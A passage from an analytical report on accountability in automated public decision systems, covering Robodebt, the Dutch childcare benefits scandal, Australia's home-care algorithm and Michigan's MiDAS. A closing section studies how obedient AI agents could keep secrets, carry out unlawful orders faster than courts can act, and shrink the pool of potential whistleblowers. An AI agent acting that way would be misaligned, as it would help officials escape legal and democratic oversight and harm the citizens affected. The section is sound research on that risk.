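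Critics think this leaves too little accountability. Monash Lens argues that a minister can escape blame for a policy by saying "I was not advised", and notes that the commission held no public hearings. Feik's *Built to fail?* objects that none of the commission's three deputies had been a judge or senior lawyer. Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* mentions that Nettle advised Kilgour throughout, which weakens that objection here. The complaint about ministers is stronger. If relying on a submission protects a minister, and officials have an incentive to leave out unwelcome advice, then ministers are safest when they are told little.

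### Whether the software hid anything

Robodebt's method of averaging annual income over 26 fortnights was easy to understand. Social Services staff saw the flaw from a description of the proposal, without looking at any code, and recipients noticed it when the letters arrived. When Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved the first settlement in 2021, he wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he found little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe it was a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later obtained emails showing that several officials had known of the legal objection and that some of them sincerely disagreed with it, so the judge was partly right.

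Officials, not the software, withheld the legal advice and removed the word "averaging", and they could have done both in a department that worked entirely on paper. Such a department could not have pursued 866,857 people, though. With fewer people to pursue, the proposal would have saved much less money, and officials would have had less reason to protect it.

Automation also made it easier to believe the Cabinet submission's misleading claim that the new approach would not change how the department calculated overpayments. The claim was defensible if it meant the formula, because compliance officers had sometimes averaged income too, but it was false about the procedure, because nobody would now look for the real figures first. An auditor who compared only the two formulas could have agreed with Ryman that nothing had changed. To find the difference, an auditor has to check who must prove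 what, and what the system does when a person doesn't reply.

Nobody relied much on the excuse that the computer had decided. Morrison pointed to the submission, and the officials who wrote it pointed to an averaging policy that was older than the software. Under the distinctions drawn earlier, the design began as a negligent but honest error. Withnell's assurance then deceived Social Services about what the system did, and Wilson's replies deceived the Ombudsman about why officials had thought it lawful. Responsibility laundering describes neither deception well, because neither official attributed the debts to the software. The documents instead support the accusation that people concealed a legal problem they knew about. An inquiry that began by examining the code would have found only the averaging calculation.

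## Separating the model's effect from the policy's: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to analyze than Robodebt, which ran on a simple formula whose flaw officials saw within a week. From 2013, the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration used a statistical model to pick out risky applications. In the same years, it applied a rule under which parents could lose their whole benefit over a small mistake. Tens of thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud, and many fell deep into debt. To determine who is responsible, an investigator has to separate the model's effects from the rule's.

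### Two comparisons

Separating the two effects starts with a list of every rule and every person between a family's application and the harm. The next step is to compare what happened with two alternatives, one with the same policy and no model, and one with the same model and a milder policy. A harm that would have happened without the model did not depend on it, although the model may have determined which families were harmed. If the milder policy would have prevented the harm, then the harm depended on the harsh policy. Some harms depend on both, and then the people responsible for the model and those responsible for the policy all have to answer for them.

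We can't observe what would have happened without the model or under a different policy, so the evidence has to come from comparable real situations: the years before the model, families whom officials selected by other means, and courts that interpreted a similar law less harshly. Most of this evidence is in the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), the report of an inquiry by the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Less than six weeks later, the inquiry committee corrected and clarified the report's chapter on data in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), so anyone quoting that chapter should read both.

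For the Dutch case the list looks like this:

| Step | Who or what decided it | Did the model take part? |
|---|---|---|
| The parent receives the benefit in advance | A law of 2005 | No |
| The office picks the file for a check | The model, a €20,000 threshold, a tip-off, a blacklist or a search by nationality | In some cases |
| Payment stops during the check | The office | A high score could trigger it |
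| An official asks for proof and finds something missing | The official, under the office's demands for evidence | Perhaps, since the official knew the score was high |
| The office sets the benefit to zero and reclaims all of it | The office's reading of the law, from 2009 | No |
| The office refuses an affordable payment plan | A default label of intent or gross negligence | No |
| The parent appeals and loses | The highest administrative court, until October 2019 | No |

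### How a small error cost the whole benefit

The Dutch state refunds part of what parents pay for childcare, from a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest. The law required parents to have a written contract with the provider and specified its contents, but it did not say what should happen to parents who didn't meet these requirements, so the benefits office had to decide.

In December 2009 one of its staff wrote a memo that made two arguments for giving nothing to parents who had not paid their own share. The first, which relied on a dictionary, was that the law calls the benefit a contribution towards costs, so a parent who bears no costs cannot receive one. The second was arithmetical. If care costs €10,000, the state refunds 90% and the parent never pays the remaining €1,000, the true cost was only €9,000, which entitles the parent to €8,100. But the parent has not paid a share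 of the €9,000 either, so the office calculates again, and repeats this until the fifty-eighth round, when the benefit falls below €24 and is too small to pay out.

Both arguments apply only to parents who paid none of their own share, not to those who paid most of it or forgot a signature. The state's lawyer advised that the office had to look at the circumstances of each case, but that it was defensible to set the benefit to zero for the time being and let the parent prove the costs. The office made zero its rule. The Council of State's judicial division, the highest court for these benefits, accepted the rule in August 2011 and extended it in December 2012 to parents who could account for part of the money. It had already held in 2008 that the office must reclaim any overpayment in full.

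Some of the early cases were serious. The division's president told the inquiry about one from 2011 in which parents had received €60,000 in a year and could account for only €1,600. But the rule stayed the same as the errors became smaller. In a 2016 case, the childcare cost €9,589.20 and the benefit was €8,313. The office questioned €296.20 of the parent's own share. The parent showed a cash withdrawal of €290 and a signed statement from the childminder, but the court rejected them because there were no receipts. Under the strict rule, the parent could lose the whole €8,313. A reduction in proportion to the missing payment would have cost the parent about €257.

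Ministers knew what the rule would do. In October 2012 officials warned Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, that a large group of parents who had used one childminding agency might have to repay one or two years' salary. On 17 December he agreed in writing to reclaim only the share that these parents had not paid. Two days later the court ruled for the office, and his officials advised him to follow the law and reclaim everything. The social affairs ministry, which was responsible for the law, declined to change it. Its minister, Lodewijk Asscher, later testified that the highest court had sided with the office and that he had seen no reason to amend the law. The office started collecting in June 2013.

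No software was involved in any of this, yet it was still unclear who was responsible. The office believed the court had told it what the law required. The court's president said in 2023 that the office had always had room to act differently. Weekers said he could not depart from the law without the social affairs ministry, and that ministry relied on the court. The Tweede Kamer committee calls this a confusion of roles. It resembles the accountability sinks that Dan Davies describes, with a court ruling in place of a computer.

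The office also treated people under suspicion as probably guilty. For a time it attached the label "intent or gross negligence" to everyone who owed more than €3,000, without investigating, and people with that label could not get a payment plan based on their income. One couple told the inquiry that their monthly repayments were more than they earned, and that the trouble started when they recorded a half-hour of care in the wrong month. The government's own figures gave little support for such suspicion. In March 2013 it was trying to recover €1.2 billion in benefits of all kinds, and it linked about 8% of that to fraud or improper use. The rest was ordinary overpayment, for instance because people had estimated their income wrongly.

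### The model and the blacklist

On 21 April 2013 a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria were defrauding the benefits system. Four days later three senior tax officials decided to speed up work on a risk model that the consultancy Deloitte was helping to develop. Staff finished it, tested it and put it into use over the long weekend of the king's inauguration, from 27 to 30 April. They wrote no functional design and did not assess the privacy risks. Experienced staff proposed the indicators, and a statistical method weighted them.

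The model compared each new application with past ones that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) reports that staff reviewed every application scoring above 0.8, plus 30 to 100 a month scoring just below that, and that the computer approved the rest. It also reports that European data protection law did not oblige the office to tell parents about the model, because a person reviewed the high scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the office suspended payments to the parents it had selected, and that the official who reviewed the file did not learn why the score was high but could label the parent a fraudster.

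One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher risk scores. Citizenship had no bearing on entitlement, since parents did not need to be Dutch to claim, only to live in the country legally. The model checked only whether a person was Dutch, not whether they had a second nationality, so accounts that describe this as a penalty for dual nationality aren't quite right. Officials did use second nationalities outside the model. When they suspected organised fraud, they searched their databases by nationality, and after an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and it is hard to see how the government could be right.

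The model stopped using the citizenship indicator in October 2018. Sattlegger and colleagues attribute this to its weak predictive power, which suggests that by then it was changing few scores. It may have mattered more in earlier years. The model also contained an indirect measure, the age of a person's citizen number, which shows roughly when an immigrant arrived.

The blacklist was a separate system called FSV, in which the tax administration recorded suspicions of fraud about roughly a quarter of a million people. NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reports the privacy regulator's finding that an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on the list, and that nobody could get off it. The benefits office did not routinely check these suspicions before it stopped or refused payments. According to an account in the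 AI Incident Database, being on the blacklist also raised a parent's score in the model.

### Running the comparisons

The same policy would still have ruined many families without the model. The first large reclaims date from 2008 to 2010, at least three years before the model existed. The parents whose case went to Weekers came to the office's attention through their childminding agency, and the Ghanaian applicants through a database search. From about 2010 the office also had a cruder filter, called "high benefit, high risk", which flagged anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year. It mostly caught the poorest parents, because they receive the largest refunds. Without the model, the office could still have selected families by computer, because this filter was a fixed rule.

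The second comparison, with the same model and a milder policy, has less direct evidence but clearly points the other way. The model was originally meant to catch likely mistakes in applications early enough to prevent a large debt later. Under a milder policy, a high score could have led to a phone call. Alexandra van Huffelen, the junior minister who dealt with the aftermath, told parliament in 2021 that the people the model ranked as most likely to have made errors had then faced a greater chance of a large correction because officials applied the law too strictly. By her account, this harm required both the model and the strict enforcement.

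A milder policy was also possible. Weekers had agreed to one for a group of parents. The Council of State asked for a hardship clause when the law was drafted, but the legislature left it out. District judges in Rotterdam ruled for parents several times, and the Council of State's judicial division overturned those rulings on appeal. In February 2014 two Rotterdam judges raised the consequences for parents at an informal meeting with members of the division, and one of them recalled complete silence. The division did not change its position until 23 October 2019, when it ruled that the same statute allowed a proportionate reduction. The Tweede Kamer committee concludes that the statute had always allowed this. Some evidence against that conclusion comes from a different high court, which hears social security appeals. It softened the fines in a similar law as early as 2014 but continued to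 treat full repayment as compulsory.

A rough calculation shows how much the model's effect and the policy's can differ. Suppose officials check 1,000 files, and every fault they find is like the one in the 2016 case, with €8,313 at stake under the strict rule and €257 under a proportionate one. Suppose also that random checks find 100 such faults and checks on files picked by the model find 200, both invented figures.

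| Sum reclaimed | Strict rule | Proportionate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Files picked by the model | €1,662,600 | €51,400 |
| Files picked at random | €831,300 | €25,700 |

Here the model doubles the sum and the strict rule multiplies it by 32. No model could have as large an effect as the strict rule, because even one that found a fault in every file would only raise the sum tenfold. The gap between the two rules shrinks as the faults get larger, and parents who could account for only €1,600 would have faced nearly the same bill under either rule.

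The model did its own damage by influencing whom the state took money from, while the table measures only how much it took. In 2019 the office gave an advisory committee figures on the applicants in its highest-risk batch. Some 82% had a household income below €20,000, compared with 7% of other applicants, and 87% were single, compared with 14%. About 21% did not have Dutch nationality, compared with under 5% of the rest. Van Huffelen attributed part of this to the size of poor families' benefits but could not rule out bias. The Tweede Kamer committee found that nobody had corrected for bias, so the model kept directing officials to the same kinds of people.

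The number of families who lost their benefit because of the model cannot be calculated. The finance ministry gave the committee program files and two training databases, from 2014 and 2019, but not the results of the model's runs, so the committee could not reconstruct how the model had worked. Nobody had tested the model's indicators, so the office had no evidence that they worked. The committee calls the model ineffective for this reason, which goes a little too far, since untested indicators may still work.

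The second comparison is also difficult because the model learned from files that officials had already judged under the strict rule. With a milder rule, some of the files it learned to treat as incorrect might have counted as correct, and it would have scored new applicants differently. So the model was partly a product of the policy, and an investigator who finds bias in such a model should look at how officials judged the cases it was trained on.

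### The resignation, the fines and the compensation

The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a general election, after a first parliamentary inquiry found violations of the basic principles of the rule of law. The Dutch government called the affair a "black page" in its history. Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker and then formed his fourth cabinet, so he kept his office despite the heaviest sanction available in a parliamentary system.

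By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received the standard compensation of €30,000 or more, a total of at least €570 million. If all 42,000 qualified, the minimum payments would cost €1.26 billion, before any larger awards, payments to children or administration. Individual debts had run to tens of thousands of euros, and in some cases to more than €100,000. Amnesty International reported that some parents would have to wait years for their money, and objected that the compensation took no account of discrimination. The €30,000 was for being wrongly accused of fraud, which is a separate harm, and parents received it whether or not the model had picked them because they were not Dutch.

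The privacy regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021 for keeping data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities and for using nationality in the model and in fraud searches. It fined the tax administration €3.7 million in April 2022 over the blacklist. Neither fine concerned the rule that took away entire benefits. The regulator oversees the use of data, and the highest court had approved the rule, so the only official penalties were for the computerised part of the affair.

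The second inquiry, which reported in February 2024, found that cabinet and parliament had failed, that the benefits office had acted unlawfully and that the courts had not protected people. Parliament had passed bad laws and then pressed ministers to be tougher on fraud. The office had promised to bring in €25 million a year from fraud control. When it fell short, it put another 2,000 claimants under intensive checks and moved staff from the department that handled objections to carry them out. The committee warned that the same thing could happen again tomorrow. The cabinet in office left the full reply to its successor, which sent it in December, according to the Dutch government's *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (2024).

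Reform was still incomplete in 2026. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that in May the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime.

### Did the algorithm do it?

Sattlegger and colleagues suggest that the Dutch government may have been the first to fall over the irresponsible use of AI. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, treats the scandal as a prime example of a model built to recover money for the state with no instruction to protect the people it accused. The best evidence for this reading is the model's treatment of citizenship, which the regulator found discriminatory. The office also hid the model from the public, and the officials who acted on its scores could not see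 the reasons for them. When the model picked out a parent partly for not being Dutch, and that parent then lost everything over a missing receipt, the model was a cause of the loss, because the parent might never have been checked without it.

But the dates don't support the larger claim. When the model went into use, the strict rule was more than three years old, the highest court had approved it, and it was already producing ruinous debts. The model's critics don't really contradict this. Amnesty states that it does not attribute all the harm to the practices it describes, and calls the model a small but important part of the affair. O'Sullivan points out that a statistically fair system can still serve a punitive policy. Retellings tend to drop these qualifications and reduce the affair to "an algorithm accused thousands of parents".

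Blaming the algorithm gives officials an excuse that they hardly used themselves. Dutch ministers played the model down and pointed to the law and the court. Critics who say that the algorithm did it leave out the official who wrote the memo, the judges who upheld it for eight years, the ministers who read the warnings and the members of parliament who voted for a law without a hardship clause. These critics had no responsibility of their own to hide, but the effect on blame is similar. A Dutch survey experiment has tested the separate question of whether the public blames officials less when a computer took part. The judges had a particular interest in the focus on the algorithm, because a public thinking only about software would have had no reason to look at them. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that in November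 2021 the head of the privacy regulator described the seriousness of their rulings against parents as unprecedented.

The record supports the second reading on the size of the harm and the first on part of its distribution. The strict rule made small errors financially ruinous with or without the model. The model helped decide which families officials looked at, partly on unlawful grounds, and nobody can now say how many were selected because of it. If only the model had been fixed, the strict rule would have ruined a different set of families. A milder rule would have reduced the stakes to a few hundred euros, but the biased model would still have directed officials to the wrong families.

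Blaming the policy can also become an excuse. Blaming "all three branches of the state" spreads responsibility across many people, and the Tweede Kamer committee says it looked more for why things had happened than for who was to blame. But it also insists that the affair was not a natural phenomenon, and its evidence often makes it possible to name individuals. Weekers and Asscher had written warnings about the debts. The three officials who brought the model forward in April 2013 were the tax administration's director-general, Peter Veld, the head of the benefits office, Gerard Blankestijn, and the head of its enforcement team, Paul Veringmeier. Veld had also tried for months to hold back the first reclaims. He told the inquiry he had learned that an official sometimes has to press the red button and refuse.

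## Checking whether staff could overrule the system

The Dutch officials who reviewed high-scoring files could clear a family, but they did not know why the score was high. Officials who defend an automated decision system often say that a human makes the final decision, and this can be true without meaning much. An override is a staff member's power to replace the system's result with a different one. To find out whether staff really had it, an investigator needs answers to four questions:

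1. Could the person who approved the result have changed it, given the law, the office's instructions and the software?
2. How often did anyone change one?
3. How long did each review take?
4. What did it cost a member of staff to disagree?

### An officer with 24 seconds

Suppose software proposes which benefit payments to stop, and one officer approves 1,200 of its proposals in an eight-hour day. That leaves an average of 24 seconds per file if she takes no breaks. If reading a file properly takes six minutes, she could read 80 in a day, and the office would need fifteen officers to read all 1,200.

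The average time per file can mislead, because a reviewer might spend ten minutes on each of 40 hard files and about four seconds on each of the rest. That is sensible if the office has a good way to identify the hard files. But if the software picks them, nobody properly checks the files it gets wrong without signaling doubt. An investigator should therefore ask for the time spent on each file.

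If she changes six of the day's 1,200 results, or 0.5%, the office could say that the software is accurate, and a critic could call her a rubber stamp. To find out who is right, somebody has to examine a random sample of the same files with enough time to do it properly. If experienced colleagues spend half an hour on each of 100 files and disagree with the software on eight, they would probably have changed about 96 of the 1,200 results. The sample is small, so the real number could be from about 50 to 180, but even 50 is far more than six.

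Suppose that approving a result takes one click, while changing it takes about fifteen minutes because it requires a written reason and a supervisor's signature. Changing 96 results would take 24 hours of work, so the officer would still be working on Monday's files on Wednesday, and her manager might notice only that she was slow.

### Australia's home-care tool

Since 1 November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has set the funding that older Australians receive for care at home. An assessor visits or phones the person and answers the tool's questions, which can take three hours in a complex case. An algorithm then uses a fixed rule to convert the answers into one of the eight funding levels in the new scheme, Support at Home. The level depends on what the person can do, how far somebody already meets their needs, and any complicating factors. A second person, the delegate,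 then makes the formal decision.

Staff can't change the level. Assessors who recommended ongoing home support had to accept the tool's result, according to talking points that officials prepared for calls to the assessors' employers just before the scheme began (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026). They could depart from it only to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a residential home. The software kept its override button, but the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the employers when managing their contracts. Those contracts are worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO).

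Assessors could overrule the tool in a small 2022 trial in which actors played the older people. In May 2025, the department's guide still told assessors they could accept or adjust the results, as HelloCare (2025) reported. But officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the override dated from the 2024–25 budget, about a year before that guide. When asked who made the decision, one official replied that it was "made by government".

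The same hearing, described in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, showed that delegates decide little. Senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, said they checked that assessors had filled in the tool correctly, and added, "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm." Officials could not say how often delegates had challenged a result. Assessors can also type notes, which help them write a support plan but do not affect the funding level.

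Sam Rae, the aged care minister, told parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm does not replace assessors. Workers disputed this in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). The department said it "does not replace assessor input", which is accurate because someone still has to enter the answers, but the algorithm has replaced assessors' judgement of how much help a person needs. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* objected that the department was blaming assessors for mistakes it had forbidden them to correct.

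Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that Pocock described one such dispute to the Senate. A man with very poor sight could reach the toilet because he knew the layout of his house. The algorithm rated him as mobile and continent and gave him level 2, although he could not see dirt or tell which medicines he was taking. Pocock said any experienced clinician would have seen that he needed level 4. The man's daughter took leave from work and moved in. Garbutt-Young reports in *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* that officials called the case "terrible" but questioned whether the assessment had been done properly. The assessor may have made a mistake, but with an override the assessor could have corrected the level that day, whatever caused the error.

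### The missing trial

The department says it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments. Staff collected them in a three-month trial in 2023, mainly to gather data for a funding scale. The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed whether the data were good enough for a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. Its reviewers wrote that they had not examined whether the system could work without a human decision-maker. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without directly affecting anyone's funding.

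The department later revised the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, but Rintoul reports that no outside clinicians checked the final version's results. Blair Comley, the department's secretary, told senators that officials had validated the work at several stages and that it was hard to say whether the final algorithm was 97% the same as the tested one. Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. That is fair if it means the final version, but the department did trial earlier ones.

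The department could have tested the final version with little extra work. Until November 2025 assessors still chose the funding level, so officials could have run the algorithm on the same people without acting on its results and counted the disagreements. The comparison would have been rough because the old scheme had only four levels, but it would still have shown what kinds of people the algorithm rated lower than the assessors did. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine has since warned that the tool takes too little account of frailty, the leading predictor of hospital stays and death among older Australians.

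### The government's case

Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told senators that under the old system people with similar needs got very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved 20–25% of packages at the highest level, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. This variation is a good argument for a common scale but a weaker one for banning exceptions, because an office that logs every override can see which regions override too freely.

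The government also argues that the old system misallocated more than $4 billion, which people had been given for home care and had not spent. In Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, Kathy Eagar and Paul Sadler calculate that this was around $14,000 for each of 293,000 people. Some had more than they needed, but others could not find a care worker, were waiting for services to start, or were saving in case they became ill. Nobody has shown how large each group was. Eagar isn't against formulas as such, since she led the design of the scale that sets funding for residential care, which also relies on an algorithm. The $4 billion shows that money went unspent under the old scheme, but not that assessors caused it.

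Rae later claimed that restoring the override would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and lengthen waits by around five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls both figures unsubstantiated. They are also hard to reconcile with Rae's statement that the tool fails only a "small number of people", because an override could cost billions only if assessors often disagreed with the algorithm. Rae could reply that assessors would often be too generous, but a comparison with independent clinicians would have tested that.

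### Reviews, a bill and a promised route

Older people can ask the department to review a decision within 28 days. On 2 June 2026 Pugh told senators that only 0.5% of 212,549 assessments had led to such a request, as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports. Liao counts 989 requests since November, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. These are the results of the 606 that the department had closed by early June:

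| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |

The department changed 22% of all decisions in closed requests, but 59% of those it either affirmed or changed. Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate, because the people who complain are not a random sample. The 0.5% isn't an error rate either. A review typically takes 90 days, according to SBS News, and those entitled to request one are old and often ill.

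On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill by the opposition senator Anne Ruston that would let assessors vary the result. Only Labor, the governing party, voted against it. The bill still needed to pass the House of Representatives. That morning Rae promised a different solution, under which a delegate could refer a case to the department's secretary, who would have discretion to decide it.

The department also let staff edit an assessment after completing it. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* criticised this change for avoiding deeper questions about the tool. Editing helps if somebody ticked the wrong box. But an assessor who entered the right answers and got the wrong result could correct it only by entering something untrue, and the file would then show that the assessor agreed with the result. An override with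 a written reason would at least record the disagreement.

In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department merely noted this recommendation and that the investigation did not establish how often the algorithm was wrong. In late November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

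The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It also expects an independent review of the algorithms to report in the first half of that year. Once the route opens, investigators should ask how many cases delegates refer, how long each one waits and how many results change.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In Australia a person at least meets or phones the applicant, but in Michigan a program could record fraud without any employee reading the file. The state's unemployment agency began using the program, called MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared claims with other records, such as those of employers, and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire if they did not match. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped checking once they found work. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud,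 and the state could demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount.

As in Robodebt, officials had built a system that treated a failure to reply as proof against the claimant. Here the inference was even weaker, because fraud requires intent and a missing reply cannot show that somebody lied on purpose. A caseworker who phoned the claimant might have learned within minutes that an employer had entered the wrong date.

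The agency stopped making findings this way in 2015. It later re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. A wider review allows a rough comparison between findings with and without human involvement:

| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some part played by an employee | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency had wrongly accused people in about 44,000 of these cases. Employees seem to have reduced errors, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even when they took part, the agency was wrong nearly half the time, so an official's statement that staff took part in a decision is weak evidence that they checked it.

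Christian Sandvig, a scholar of algorithms, says in a TIME article quoted by the University of Michigan that officials tended to blame the "unknowable nature" of the algorithms and did not take responsibility for the results. This is his summary, not a quotation from an official. If officials did say it, they were wrong about the step that mattered most, because anyone at the agency could have understood the rule that no reply meant fraud, and somebody there had accepted it. In 2022 Michigan's highest court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

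### Why staff who may overrule often don't

Restoring an override doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's result over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It can lead people to act on a wrong result or miss a problem because the computer didn't flag it. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, students monitored instruments with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to flag a problem, they missed it more often than students who worked without one.

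The other reason is that agreeing can be safer for staff. The legal scholar Harry Surden describes a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, the court file contains a precise-looking number that the judge ignored. A school therapist told The New Yorker that he would be unlikely to contradict an AI evaluation that a pupil might be suicidal, because he could be held liable. He might therefore follow the evaluation even if he was quite sure it was wrong.

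The economist Alex Albright measured how algorithmic recommendations affected bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received them in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely. For example, if judges would otherwise have been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases, they would have been lenient in 45 with a lenient recommendation.

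Albright thinks judges expect the recommendation to take part of the blame if a released defendant offends again. The study is better evidence on this than the Eau Claire interviews, but the motive is still an inference, as judges may simply have trusted the algorithm. The result also doesn't show that they decided badly. Judges who feared blame may have been jailing people who posed little danger, and the recommendation may have let them stop.

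An auditor can try to find out whether staff approve the system's results out of trust or fear. First, experienced staff decide a sample of closed files without seeing the system's results. Then a comparable group decides the same files with the results shown. The auditor promises both groups that nothing will go on their records. If the second group agrees with the system much more often than the first, automation bias is a likely cause, because these staff have nothing to fear. If both groups often disagree with results that staff approved in real work, those approvals probably came from pressure on the job, such as deadlines, supervisors or the risk of blame.

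The remedies differ too. Staff who trust the software too much need more time and should form a view before they see its result. Staff who are afraid need a manager who will defend a reasonable override that turns out badly. In Australia, assessors already appear willing to disagree. Pugh told senators that their most common complaint was about being unable to change the results, more than about the results themselves. The president of the geriatric medicine society said that some staff had resigned because they could do nothing about results they thought were wrong. If the government restores the assessors' override, it will also have to decide whether to keep checking each use of it against their employers' contracts.

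## Judging whether power moved to the top of government

Staff who can overrule a system protect the people whose files they handle, and they also limit the minister's power. A minister's order to stop payments has no effect until somebody carries it out. If a program does that, the minister needs fewer people to agree. To judge whether power moved to the top of government, an investigator has to find out how much power the staff lost and who gained it, which may be the minister, a back office or the firm that runs the software.

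### Why leaders depend on civil servants

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that practical difficulties have limited American presidents more than the constitution has. He cites President Truman's prediction that his successor Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen. One person cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees. Staff can delay an instruction or interpret it narrowly, and many never learn what the president wants.

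They can also resist openly. A lawyer can put an objection on file, as Social Services staff did before Robodebt began. American law protects officials from punishment at work if they refuse to break the law, and those who carry out an unlawful order may face prosecution under a later president. Others resign or talk to the press. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists scandals that came out because employees spoke up, including the massacre by American soldiers at My Lai in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

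This check is weaker in practice than it sounds. Robodebt ran for more than four years although officials had identified the legal problem before it started. In the Netherlands, the head of the tax administration held back the first childcare reclaims for months and then let his staff collect them. An investigator should therefore ask for cases from the years before a new system in which staff delayed or refused an order, and find out what happened next, rather than assume that the system removed a working check.

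### What obedient software would change

O'Keefe and his co-authors, two of whom work at the Institute for Law & AI, are mainly concerned with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. They expect future agents to be able to do much of a civil servant's work. An agent has no career to protect and need not fear prosecution. Unless the law requires otherwise, they expect developers to build government agents that obey their superiors and ultimately the president. They also expect these agents to keep the government's secrets, which would give officials a reason to use them for the most controversial work.

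If AI agents finished an unlawful action in minutes, a court could not stop it in time, and the victims could only sue afterwards. They might not know whom to sue, because an agent acting online can hide that it works for the government.

Even software that isn't very advanced can weaken these checks by reducing the number of people involved. Rozenshtein reports that in Project Maven, a US military program that analyses video, 20 people with AI do work that used to take 2,000. Suppose each person on an abusive project independently has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one speaks up is about 86% with 2,000 people and about 2% with 20. Real colleagues influence one another, so a large office may stay silent out of shared fear, but a leader with something to hide is still safer with the smaller group.

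Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the White House. Four of them would extend what a president can do:

- AI would make cyberattacks and similar threats so frequent that a state of emergency never really ended. Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, and more than 40 national emergencies are already in force.
- Software could detect and punish every breach of a law. Officials now have to choose which cases to pursue, and Congress set harsh penalties expecting them to overlook minor ones.
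- The government could send each citizen different persuasive messages in enormous numbers. The constitution's guarantee of free speech does not limit what the government itself says.
- Secrecy would surround military and intelligence systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box".

AI could also give a president more control over the government itself. Under unitary executive theory, which the US Supreme Court increasingly accepts, the president must control everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein imagines a model, trained on a president's speeches and orders, that checks every agency memo against the president's known views. Presidents have time for perhaps twenty or thirty issues, but the model could supply a presidential opinion on a wetlands permit that the president had never heard of.

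Rozenshtein bases these forecasts on what the law allows and what the technology can do, not on evidence that a president has done what they describe. Robodebt came close to automatic enforcement and produced a large number of false debts. Enforcing the law against everyone mostly multiplies errors if the method of detecting breaches is bad.

### Four signs to measure

An investigator can look for four signs that power has moved upward. Each requires measurements from before and after the AI system was introduced.

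| Sign | Records to ask for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rule | The list of accounts that can edit thresholds, prompts or model versions, and the log of edits | The account holder may only be following instructions |
| How many approvals a change needs | The sign-off procedure, and the dates on which people really signed | Some may have signed without seeing anything |
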